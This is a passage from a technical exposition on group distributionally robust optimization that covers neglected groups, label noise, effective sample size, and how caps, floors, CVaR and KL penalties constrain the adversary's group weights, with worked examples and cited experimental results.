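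All these guarantees assume convex losses, which deep networks do not have. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proves the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate for a related algorithm, but only if the network's internal features stay fixed during training. For their main comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues chose the training epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it relies on the validation data rather than the convergence theorem.

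### Neglected groups

Step 4 scales each example's effect by the weight of its group. At a weight of 0.00005, an example from A moves the model one twenty-thousandth as far as it would at a weight of 1. Because the algorithm draws groups with equal probability, half of the examples it draws in a two-group problem then have almost no effect.

The accumulated losses also make the weights slow to recover. Suppose again that $\eta=0.1$ and that B's loss has exceeded A's by 0.5 for 200 steps. If A's loss then rose to 1 above B's, the weights would take another 100 steps to become equal. Until then, the model would train mostly on B even though A had the higher loss.

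Zhang and colleagues warn that a single outlier group can dominate group DRO in this way while training neglects the others. That neglect may be optimal under the objective, as at $c=1.5$, but the delay in recovering is a fault of the algorithm under any objective.

### Few examples behind each gradient

Weight on a small group makes the training objective noisier. If individual losses have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every group and group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, the variance of the estimated weighted loss is $\sigma^2\sum_gq_g^2/n_g$. A plain average would have the same variance with

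$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_gq_g^2/n_g}$$

examples. On Waterbirds, weights equal to the data shares give an effective sample of all 4,795 images. Putting all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land reduces it to 56, and putting half the weight on them gives at most 224.

*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) demonstrates an extreme case of this effect in a synthetic experiment. Three groups had 499, 499 and 2 training examples, and the correct decision boundary rotated by 30 degrees from each group to the next. The middle group's boundary served all three best. To target it, Group DRO split the weight equally between the two outer groups, one of which had only 2 examples. By the formula above, this left an effective sample of about 8.

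Piratla and colleagues compared group DRO with their own method, common gradient descent (CGD), which favors groups whose gradients reduce the average loss over all groups. CGD trained mostly on the middle group. On test data, the worst-group loss was 0.59 with CGD and 0.77 with group DRO, and CGD's learned parameters varied less between runs. Group DRO's weights were suitable for the population losses, but it had to estimate one of those losses from two examples.

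Small batches add more noise because they may contain few or no examples of a group. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) list this in *STaR-DRO* as one cause of unstable weights. They also report that standard group DRO lowered label scores on three of four Llama language models.

Finer groups have fewer examples each. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced four groups with 64, defined by hair color and five other attributes. Worst-group accuracy, still measured on the original four groups, fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ERM. The 64 groups used wearing lipstick as a substitute for gender, so the finer division may not account for the whole drop.

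### Mislabeled and irreducibly hard data

High loss can also mean that the labels are wrong. In another experiment, all three groups followed the same true rule, but Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in one group. The noisy group had 450 examples, and the two clean groups had 450 and 100. The noisy group's loss stayed above the others', and group DRO trained on that group alone.

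The test for a one-group solution explains why. With a fifth of the labels flipped at random, the best possible prediction gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. The resulting cross-entropy on the noisy group is

$$-0.8\ln0.8-0.2\ln0.2\approx0.50.$$

On clean data, the same predictions have a loss of $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$. Even a model that is ideal for the noisy group therefore has its highest loss on that group, so the adversary keeps its weight there.

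On clean test labels, the worst group loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with CGD. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with group DRO and 88.8% with CGD. Since all the groups shared one rule, the clean examples would have helped the noisy group too. The experiment shows that group DRO can concentrate weight on a noisy group, but the reported comparison is with CGD, so it does not measure how much group DRO loses relative to ERM.

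The problem is more direct when the adversary reweights individual examples. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two such methods on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. One of them, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction of the examples. The other limits the chi-square divergence of the weights from uniform weights. Both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped between epochs.

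Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ERM in each of five rounds. Both methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable and less accurate again, but had little effect on ERM. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal, because removing high-loss examples takes away whatever the adversary would have upweighted, including correctly labeled but difficult examples.

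Their remedy, DORO, ignores a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch. On CelebA, it improved both measures of accuracy for CVaR:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% |

Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model in each case, so the figures are optimistic for settings where the groups are unknown.

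These results do not fully apply to group DRO, because a mislabeled example can gain weight there only if its whole group does. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) likewise says that predefined groups prevent the adversary from forming a "group" from labeling errors. Errors spread evenly across the groups raise all the groups' losses together, so the danger for group DRO is errors that cluster in one group, as in Piratla and colleagues' experiment.

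The definition of the loss also affects how much weight goes to data the model cannot learn from. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on mathematics problems grouped by the model's recent success rate. The loss compares four attempts at the same problem. If all four fail, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, no attempt is better than the others, and the loss reduces to a penalty for departing from the original model. A problem therefore does not have a high loss merely because the model can never solve it. Compared with training with uniform weights, the method improved the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 9% to 13%.

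Group DRO has had mixed results on real data with clear group structure. Piratla and colleagues compared it with ERM in five evaluations from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. Group DRO did worse in four, though mostly by less than the variation between runs. Three of those four tested the models on hospitals, countries or time periods outside the training data, which group DRO is not guaranteed to handle. In the fifth, toxic comment detection, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%.

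### Networks that fit all their training data

Once a large network fits all its training data, the group losses tie near zero and the weights have little influence. For fixed weights, a short calculation shows how that influence fades. An example's margin $s$ measures how strongly the model's score favors the correct label. When the margin is large, the usual classification loss is about $e^{-s}$. Multiplying it by a weight $a$ gives

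$$ae^{-s}=e^{-(s-\ln a)},$$

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. This matters when margins are around 5. If training continues until they are in the hundreds, it hardly matters at all.

Sagawa and colleagues restored the influence of the weights by preventing a perfect fit. They used either a strong penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual one, or early stopping, which ended training after one epoch for images and three for text. The test accuracies were as follows:

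| Dataset | Training | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
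| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, regularization without the adversary greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. A regularized network cannot fit every example, and ERM minimizes average loss, so the errors fall where they raise that average least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Under regularization, lowering one group's loss can again raise another's, and the group weights determine which group has the higher loss. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping did.

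Later work has qualified these 2019 experiments. Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed weights that favored small groups. Worst-group accuracy with fixed weights and group DRO was 86.9% and 85.0%, respectively, on Waterbirds, and 84.3% and 86.1% on CelebA. Much of the gain on images therefore seems to come from giving small groups more weight in a regularized network, whether or not an adversary chooses the weights. On MultiNLI, the adversary made a clear difference, as it had in the comparison with equal sampling.

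There may be alternatives to strong regularization. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* gives the adversary and the learner separate objectives and modifies the learner's loss with a temperature, a factor that rescales the model's scores. The modified loss can provably trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others, even when the classifier fits all its training data.

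### The case for a one-group solution

If only the worst-off group matters, concentrating the weight on it can be right. At $c=1.5$ in the running example, the one-group solution $\theta=1$ has a loss of 1 on A and 1.5 on B. Moving to $\theta=0.9$ would lower A's loss to 0.81 and raise B's to 1.51. Many people would accept this trade, but a strict max-min rule forbids it because it increases the loss of B, the worst-off group.

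Someone who holds this view can accept the neglect of A without contradiction. Neither oscillation nor a small effective sample shows that the objective is wrong. Oscillation is a problem with the optimizer, and smaller steps may fix it. An effective sample of a few dozen examples is a reason to collect more data from the small group or to regularize more strongly.

The defense depends on the loss measuring how badly off a group is. In the experiment with flipped labels, the noisy group's training loss was high because its labels were wrong, and its members had no greater need than anyone else. Training on that group alone followed the max-min rule only for the recorded losses, not for the people or things those losses were supposed to represent. A group whose data are inherently unpredictable is a harder case. Its members do receive worse predictions, but once the model predicts their outcomes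 as well as it can, more weight cannot reduce their loss.

A rule that puts the worst-off group first can still take the other groups into account. The leximin rule ranks models that are equally good for the worst-off group by how well they serve the next-worst group, and so on. Group DRO has no such tie-breaker, so which of those models training produces depends on the optimizer and its starting point.

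## What do limits on how far each weight may move do?

The most direct way to keep the adversary from putting all its weight on one group is to limit each weight separately. The designer chooses reference weights $p_1,\dots,p_m$, usually the groups' shares of the training data, and restricts the ratio $q_g/p_g$ for every group. A cap (upper limit) on this ratio keeps any one group from dominating the training, and a floor (lower limit) keeps the training from ignoring any group. Caps and floors can be equivalent with two groups, but they usually lead to different solutions with three or more.

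### Caps and the greedy rule

A cap has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and allows the weights

$$Q_\alpha=\Bigl\{q\in\Delta_m:\ q_g\le\frac{p_g}{\alpha}\ \text{ for every group } g\Bigr\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, no weight can exceed its reference weight. Both sets of weights sum to one, so $q=p$ and training is ERM. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest reference weight, every group's limit is at least one, so the cap has no effect and training is group DRO.

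Oren and colleagues note that if the reference weights are the data shares, weights $q$ satisfy the cap exactly when the training distribution can be split into a part of size $\alpha$ with the mix $q$ and a remainder of size $1-\alpha$ with some other mix.

For a fixed model, the adversary can maximize the weighted loss greedily. It ranks the groups from highest loss to lowest and gives each its full limit $p_g/\alpha$ in turn until the weights sum to one, with the last group to receive weight getting whatever is left. No other allocation does better, because moving a weight of $\delta$ from a group with a lower loss to one with a higher loss raises the weighted loss by $\delta$ times the difference between their losses, and such a move is possible unless all the groups with higher losses are already at their limits.

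If three groups have losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the reference weights are uniform and the cap is 1.5 (so $\alpha=2/3$), then each weight can be at most 0.5. The greedy rule gives 0.5 to each of the first two groups and nothing to the third, for a weighted loss of 0.95.

In the running example with $c=1.5$, where group DRO gives B all the weight, setting $\alpha=0.4$ limits B's weight to $0.2/0.4=0.5$. The lowest loss the learner can attain, $h(w)=w(2.5-w)$, rises with B's weight up to $w=1$, so the adversary gives B the maximum weight of 0.5. The model is then $\theta=0.5$, with losses of 0.25 on A and 1.75 on B, compared with 1 and 1.5 under group DRO.

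At $c=0.2$, the unconstrained saddle point gives B a weight of 0.6, three times its share of the data. A cap of 3 or more on this ratio therefore changes nothing. Setting $\alpha=0.4$ caps it at 2.5, which reduces B's weight to 0.5 and raises its loss from 0.36 to 0.45.

This tighter cap also stops the oscillation that occurred when both players made full best responses. B has the higher loss at the ERM solution, so the adversary raises B's weight to 0.5 and the learner moves to $\theta=0.5$. B still has the higher loss there, so neither player moves again. With a looser cap of 4, B's weight can reach 0.8. The learner then overshoots to $\theta=0.8$, A becomes the worse group, and the oscillation resumes. A cap stops the oscillation only if it is tight enough to limit the weights at the saddle point.

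A cap relative to the data shares also guarantees a minimum effective sample size. If there are $n$ training examples and group $g$ has $n_g=np_g$ of them, then

$$\sum_g\frac{q_g^2}{n_g}=\frac1n\sum_gq_g\,\frac{q_g}{p_g}\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},$$

so the effective sample, which is one divided by this sum, is at least $\alpha n$. On Waterbirds, a cap of 10 ensures an effective sample of about 480 images, compared with as few as 56 under group DRO.

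### The CVaR formula

A cap turns the adversary's problem into an average over the worst part of the data. For any number $\eta$ and any weights that satisfy the cap,

$$\sum_gq_gL_g=\eta+\sum_gq_g(L_g-\eta)\le\eta+\frac1\alpha\sum_gp_g(L_g-\eta)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The inequality drops the negative terms and raises the remaining weights to their limits. The two sides are equal if the weights follow the greedy rule and $\eta$ is the loss of the last group to receive any weight. Groups with higher losses are then at their limits, and groups with lower losses have no weight. Hence

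$$\max_{q\in Q_\alpha}\sum_gq_gL_g=\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\sum_gp_g(L_g-\eta)_+\Bigr\}.$$

The right-hand side is the dual formula for CVaR at level $\alpha$. Here, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data when each example is assigned its group's average loss. For the three groups above, $\eta=0.9$ gives $0.9+1.5\cdot\tfrac13\cdot0.1=0.95$, the same value the greedy rule gave.

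Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, prove this formula for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. They first average the loss over all outcomes that can occur with the same inputs. If the group label is the only input considered, their result becomes the group formula.

Averaging losses before applying CVaR keeps the adversary from putting weight on points just because they are noisy. In a toy regression by Duchi and colleagues, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy outcomes. The other 15% lie to the left, have no noise and follow a line with the opposite slope. ERM fits the right side and has an average error of 1 on the left. CVaR over individual points concentrates weight on the noisy, high-loss points on the right. Only CVaR over averaged losses produced a line that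 worked for both sides.

The formula also replaces the adversary with a single extra variable, $\eta$, which the learner can minimize over together with $\theta$. If the group losses are convex in $\theta$, the joint problem is convex too. But the formula requires each group's exact average loss, and a small batch gives only a noisy estimate. Taking the positive part of that estimate overstates the result on average, because negative values become zero and no longer offset positive ones. For this reason, Oren and colleagues use the greedy rule in their algorithm instead of the dual formula.

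### Floors

A floor with parameter $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 requires $q_g\ge\varepsilon p_g$ for every group. The required minimums add up to $\varepsilon$, and the adversary can distribute the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ as it likes. Every allowed set of weights therefore has the form

$$q=\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)r,\qquad r\in\Delta_m.$$

The adversary's best choice for $r$ is to put everything on the worst group, so the objective becomes

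$$\max_q\sum_gq_gL_g(\theta)=\varepsilon\sum_gp_gL_g(\theta)+(1-\varepsilon)\max_gL_g(\theta).$$

A floor mixes ERM with group DRO in fixed proportions. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, three groups with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 get weights of $2/3$, $1/6$ and $1/6$, and the weighted loss is 0.85.

Unlike group DRO, this objective breaks ties among models that are equally good for the worst group by selecting the one with the lowest average loss. It also allows some trades that a strict max-min rule rules out, such as the move from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=0.9$ in the running example with $c=1.5$. A floor of just 0.125 makes $\theta=0.9$ the solution, because A then keeps a weight of 0.1.

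A floor of 0.625 gives A a weight of at least $0.625\cdot0.8=0.5$, which leaves at most 0.5 for B. For both values of $c$, this floor produces the same model as the cap with $\alpha=0.4$, $\theta=0.5$. The two constraints would differ if A were the harder group. The cap would allow A a weight of up to 2, which is no limit, while the floor would still reserve a weight of 0.125 for B.

The bigger difference is in how they treat small groups. A cap limits a group's weight in proportion to its share, but a floor lets the adversary add the same amount, $1-\varepsilon$, to any group, however small. On Waterbirds, a cap of 10 limits the weight of waterbirds on land to about 12%, whereas a floor of 0.5 lets it reach 51%, which reduces the effective sample to about 216 images. A designer worried about estimating a loss from too few examples therefore needs a cap, since a floor barely helps.

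The floor objective can also be written as the average loss plus $1-\varepsilon$ times the gap between the largest loss and the average. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret such a gap as a measure of how sensitive the expected cost is to errors in the reference distribution. They show that optimizing against the worst case in a small allowed set approximately trades expected cost against such a measure, for many kinds of set. With a floor, this tradeoff is exact for a set of any size. They recommend plotting expected cost against sensitivity for a range of set sizes and choosing a size from the curve. They object to setting the size by a customary confidence level such as 95%, because nothing connects that level to good performance on new data.

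### Where the extreme points go

Limits on the ratios make the allowed set smaller, but it still has corners, or extreme points. Suppose each weight must lie between a lower limit $\varepsilon p_g$ and an upper limit $\kappa p_g$. At an extreme point of this set, at most one weight lies strictly between its limits. If two did, we could shift the same small amount of weight between them in either direction without breaking any limit. The original weights would be the average of the two results, so they would not be an extreme point.

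Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) use this argument in medical statistics. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, they bound how far a treatment's average effect in a target population could differ from its average effect in a randomized trial. They assume that each outcome is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times as likely in the target population as in the trial. They first show that an extreme point takes only the two limiting ratios, except possibly at one outcome. They then show that, in the worst case, all outcomes above some threshold have one ratio and all those below it have the other. Otherwise, moving probability from a lower outcome with the high ratio to a higher outcome with the low ratio would raise the mean.

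The same reasoning applies to groups, with losses in place of outcomes. Unless there are ties, the adversary's best reply to a fixed model is still a corner, but of the set of weights the limits allow rather than of the whole simplex. For three groups with uniform reference weights, a cap of 1.5 times the reference weights moves the corners of the triangle to the midpoints of its sides, where two groups have a weight of 0.5 and the third has none. A cap of 2 times replaces the triangle with a hexagon whose corners have weights of $2/3$, $1/3$ and 0 in some order. A floor keeps the triangle but shrinks it toward the reference weights, so its corners no longer touch the edge of the simplex.

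A cap guarantees group $g$ some weight only if the other groups cannot hold all the weight between them. Their limits add up to $(1-p_g)/\alpha$, which is less than one exactly when $\alpha>1-p_g$. With uniform reference weights, the cap must therefore be below $m/(m-1)$ times the reference weight, which is 1.5 times for three groups and about 1.11 times for ten. Training under such tight caps is close to training with fixed weights. In general, only a floor guarantees an interior mixture, where every group has positive weight, while leaving the adversary much freedom.

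The limits replace the equal-loss condition at the saddle point with a threshold loss. Groups above the threshold have their maximum weight, groups below it have their minimum weight, and only groups exactly at it can have a weight in between. One group can therefore have the highest loss while groups with lower losses also have positive weight, as happens in the running example with the cap of 2.5.

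The limits make jumps in the weights smaller, but the best reply is still discontinuous. Under the cap of 1.5, if the third group's loss rose from 0.2 to 0.91, that group would displace the second, and its weight would jump from 0 to 0.5 when its loss passed the second group's.

### Both limits together

A floor and a cap combine simply. The floor assigns each group $\varepsilon p_g$, and the greedy rule then distributes the remaining $1-\varepsilon$, starting with the worst group, until each group reaches $\kappa p_g$. The weighted loss is

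$$\varepsilon\sum_gp_gL_g+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\kappa-\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta$ is the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the data. The three-group example gives the following best replies:

| Limits on the ratio | Weight on loss 1.0 | Weight on loss 0.9 | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
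| Cap of 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Asiaee and colleagues obtain the special case $\varepsilon=1/\Lambda$ and $\kappa=\Lambda$, where $\beta=1/(\Lambda+1)$. With $\Lambda=2$, the worst case is half the overall average plus half the average over the worst third.

Their simulations show the effect of setting the limits too tight or too loose. With $\Lambda=1$, which allows no shift in outcomes, the intervals for the treatment effect almost never contained the true value. With $\Lambda=1.4$, they contained it in 97.6% of runs and had an average width of 1.36. With $\Lambda=2$, they always contained it, but the width doubled to about 2.8. Assuming only that outcomes were bounded gave a width of 14.6. As the trial grew, the ordinary confidence interval, which ignores the shift, became narrower and contained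 the true effect less often.

To avoid committing to one value of $\Lambda$, they also propose reporting the smallest value at which the trial's conclusion would no longer hold and letting readers judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. For group weights, an analyst could likewise report the smallest cap at which a model's worst-case loss exceeds an acceptable level.

Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FedeRage*, study federated learning in which devices take part in training with unknown and unequal probabilities. In one illustration, three devices are each available with probability 0.3 per round and two with probability 0.05, so simple averaging favors the three that participate more often. FedeRage has each device minimize $1-\gamma$ times its average loss plus $\gamma$ times the CVaR at level $\alpha$. This amounts to a floor of $1-\gamma$ and a cap of $\kappa=(1-\gamma)+\gamma/\alpha$,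 and each device stores only one extra number.

The reference distribution depends on which devices take part, so the server does not know it, but it does not need to estimate it either. The adversary reweights small batches of data rather than whole devices, so a device that rarely takes part gains weight only to the extent that its batches have high losses.

Rahimi and Kalogerias prove convergence for convex losses, with a worst-case error bound proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the cap $\kappa$ is 5.5, so matching the bound for ordinary averaging takes about 30 times as many rounds. In their experiments on three benchmarks, however, FedeRage converged faster than the methods they compared it with.

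Fodeh and colleagues limit the training multipliers rather than the adversary's weights. They convert each weight's ratio to the reference into a multiplier between 1 and a chosen maximum, so a group to which the adversary gives no weight still trains at normal strength. Their tests of different settings illustrate the need for some such safeguard. With aggressive settings, the adversary put more than 94% of its weight on two of nine groups and none on another. With the settings they preferred, the two hardest groups each had about a quarter of the weight. They warn that when the weights concentrate further, training loses information about groups that are difficult but not the most difficult.

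### Weights that depend on rank

Caps and floors belong to a wider family of constraints studied in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022), which covers max-min training with any convex allowed set that contains the uniform weights. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka argue for a cap when some groups are outliers, as may happen when another algorithm generated the groups. If the cap forces the adversary to spread its weight over a larger fraction of the groups than the fraction that are outliers, the objective includes some ordinary groups.

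A cap can also be measured relative to uniform weights. If each weight can be at most $1/k$, the objective is the average loss of the $k$ worst groups. The meaning of a given cap depends on the reference weights. In the running example, a limit of 0.5 on B's weight is a cap of 2.5 relative to the data shares but a cap of 1 relative to uniform weights. Applying that cap of 1 to both groups fixes both weights at one half.

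More generally, the designer can choose decreasing numbers $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots\ge a_m\ge0$ that sum to one and assign them to the groups in order of loss:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^ma_iL_{(i)}(\theta),$$

where $L_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest group loss. The allowed set is the convex hull of all the orderings of $a_1,\dots,a_m$. Group DRO is the case $(1,0,\dots,0)$, and the average over the $k$ worst groups is the case with $k$ entries of $1/k$ followed by zeros. A floor relative to uniform weights is also in this family: its largest entry is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m$ and all the others are $\varepsilon/m$.

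Steeply decreasing weights such as 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 prioritize the worst group, then the next worst, and so on. Soma and colleagues connect this case with the leximin rule. The match is only approximate in general, because with any fixed positive weights, a large enough gain for the second-worst group can outweigh a small loss for the worst.

Their algorithm draws a group according to the adversary's current weights, draws one example from it and updates the model. It then raises that group's weight according to the loss, divided by the chance of having drawn the group, and moves the weights back into the allowed set. For group DRO, the error bound after $T$ examples is proportional to

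$$\sqrt{\frac{G^2D^2+M^2m}{T}},$$

where $G$ limits the slope of the loss, $D$ the size of the parameter set and $M$ the loss itself. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it learns about the groups by drawing single examples. The same upper bound holds for all rank-based weights, and the extra step of returning to the allowed set takes little more time than sorting the groups. A cap therefore adds almost nothing to the computing cost. Whether it improves the model is another matter. Their experiments, on census income data and synthetic data with up to 100 groups, compare the speed of algorithms for group DRO without a cap.

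### Topic CVaR: a cap and a floor in practice

Topic CVaR, a 2019 method for language models by Oren and colleagues, provided the fullest early test of a cap on group weights. They sorted the training sentences into 10 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and capped the topics' weights. They also subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each topic's loss, and the method was less robust without this correction.

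At each training step, the algorithm ranks the topics by their past losses and applies the greedy rule. It then multiplies each sentence's effect on the model by its topic's ratio $q_g/p_g$. Under a pure cap, this ratio is $1/\alpha$ for about a fraction $\alpha$ of the data and zero for nearly all the rest, so the model learns only from the currently worst topics.

Training was unstable for small $\alpha$, so Oren and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$ wherever the setting called for a smaller value, set a minimum ratio of 0.1, and ranked the topics by moving averages that favor recent losses. The tested method therefore kept the ratio between 0.1 and 5.

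The experiments used Transformer language models trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews plus varying amounts of newswire text. The number of review sentences stayed the same, so any loss of performance on reviews came from the added news. When reviews made up 70% or more of the text, ordinary training did well, and a little news helped. When reviews made up less than 40%, the perplexity of ordinarily trained models on reviews rose by up to 10 points. Stopping training early did not help much.

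Topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points when reviews made up 10% of the training text. This reversed about half of the increase caused by adding news text. The result was close to that of a version given the source corpus of each sentence. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, topic CVaR reduced perplexity by 4 points compared with ordinary training.

The guarantee behind the cap does not apply to the 5.5-point result. Reviews made up a tenth of the training data, so a population of only reviews increases their share by a factor of 10, but with $\alpha=0.2$ the adversary could increase a topic's share by a factor of at most 5. The method still helped, presumably because shifting the weights part of the way toward reviews is better than not shifting them. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the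 cap.

The clearest evidence shows that a cap's effect depends on the choice of groups. When Oren and colleagues applied the same cap of 5 to individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture. The worst fifth of the sentences could consist entirely of garbled text, unlike anything a user would write. Averaging over topics prevents this, for the same reason that averaging over noisy outcomes helped in Duchi and colleagues' regression.

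A wrong value of $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on the mixture. With no news in the training data, the most conservative setting, $\alpha=0.2$, gave a perplexity 2 points higher than ordinary training. When reviews made up 10% of the text, every value of $\alpha$ tested did better than ordinary training, and the increase in perplexity from a wrong $\alpha$ was roughly proportional to the error in $\alpha$.

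## What do divergence balls and penalties on the weights do?

Caps and floors limit each weight separately. A divergence constraint limits or penalizes the total distance between the adversary's weights and the reference weights, so a large shift toward one group leaves less room for other shifts. The adversary then usually gives groups with higher loss progressively more weight, instead of raising one group's weight to its cap before moving to the next. How the weights increase with loss depends on the divergence used, most often KL or chi-square.

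### A price on distance

Suppose that the adversary pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence from the reference weights $p$. For a fixed model, it solves

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\Bigl\{\sum_gq_gL_g-\tau\sum_gq_g\log\frac{q_g}{p_g}\Bigr\}.$$

The solution is

$$q^*_g=\frac{p_ge^{L_g/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_hp_he^{L_h/\tau}.$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $L_g=\tau\log(q^*_g/p_g)+\tau\log Z$. Substituting this for $L_g$ turns the adversary's objective into

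$$\tau\log Z-\tau\sum_gq_g\log\frac{q_g}{q^*_g}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. It is never negative and is zero only at $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the only best reply. The learner's objective becomes

$$\tau\log\sum_gp_ge^{L_g/\tau},$$

a log-sum-exp function, which smoothly approximates the largest loss. Its gradient is the average of the groups' gradients under the weights $q^*$, so the learner can minimize it directly, without a separate adversary.

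Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, state the same result for weights on individual examples and give its two limits. As $\tau$ falls to zero, all the weight goes to the highest loss, as in group DRO. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach the reference weights, as in ERM. When $\tau$ is large, the objective is approximately the average loss plus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance of the group losses.

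The ratio of two groups' weights depends on the difference between their losses divided by $\tau$. For the three groups with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and uniform reference weights, setting $\tau=0.5$ gives weights of 0.495, 0.405 and 0.100, whereas the cap of 1.5 gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

A penalty also implies a cap and a floor on each ratio $q_g/p_g$. If the largest and smallest losses differ by $R$, every ratio lies between $e^{-R/\tau}$ and $e^{R/\tau}$. These limits tighten as the losses get closer together, while caps and floors set by the designer stay fixed.

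### Why the reply is unique and smooth

Without a penalty, the adversary's payoff is linear in the weights, so it has many best replies when groups tie. Subtracting the KL divergence makes the payoff strictly concave, which leaves only one best reply. If there were two, the weights halfway between them would have a higher payoff than either, which is impossible.

The unique best reply also changes gradually with the losses. A group's weight rises with its own loss at the rate $q^*_g(1-q^*_g)/\tau$, which is at most $1/(4\tau)$. With $\tau=0.5$ and uniform reference weights, two groups with losses of 0.500 and 0.501 get weights of 0.4995 and 0.5005. Without the penalty, they would get weights of 0 and 1.

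This smoothness can stop the oscillation that full best responses caused in the running example at $c=0.2$. Under a KL penalty, when $\theta$ changes, the adversary's next weight on B changes by at most $1/(2\tau)$ times as much, and the learner then sets $\theta$ equal to that weight. If $\tau$ is above 0.5, that factor is below 1, so every round brings the players closer to the saddle point.

The stability costs some protection. With $\tau=1$, the players settle at a weight of about 0.31 on B, where B's loss is 0.68, compared with 0.36 at the unconstrained saddle point. In general, the equal-loss condition gives way to a graded one, in which

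$$L_g-\tau\log\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

is the same for every group. A group can have a higher ratio of weight to reference weight than another only if it also has a higher loss.

Wang and colleagues tested a KL term in a synthetic classification task. A misleading feature agreed with the label in 99.9% and 90% of the examples in the two training environments, but in only 20% and 0.1% of those in the two test environments. The adversary was a second neural network that weighted the examples within each environment. Adding the KL term raised the effective sample from 41% to 70% of the examples and worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 68.4%. In the easiest version of the task, accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The experiment supports limiting the concentration of weights in general, but it does not measure the effect of a KL penalty on group weights, because its weights were on examples and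 its objective also penalized instability across environments.

### A budget instead of a price

A KL ball allows any weights whose divergence from the reference weights is at most $\rho$. By Lagrange duality, its worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\tau\ge0}\Bigl\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\sum_gp_ge^{L_g/\tau}\Bigr\},$$

where the value at $\tau=0$ is the largest loss. For a fixed model, the best reply has the same exponential form as before, with $\tau$ adjusted until the divergence equals $\rho$. In the three-group example, a radius of 0.154 gives the same weights as a price of 0.5.

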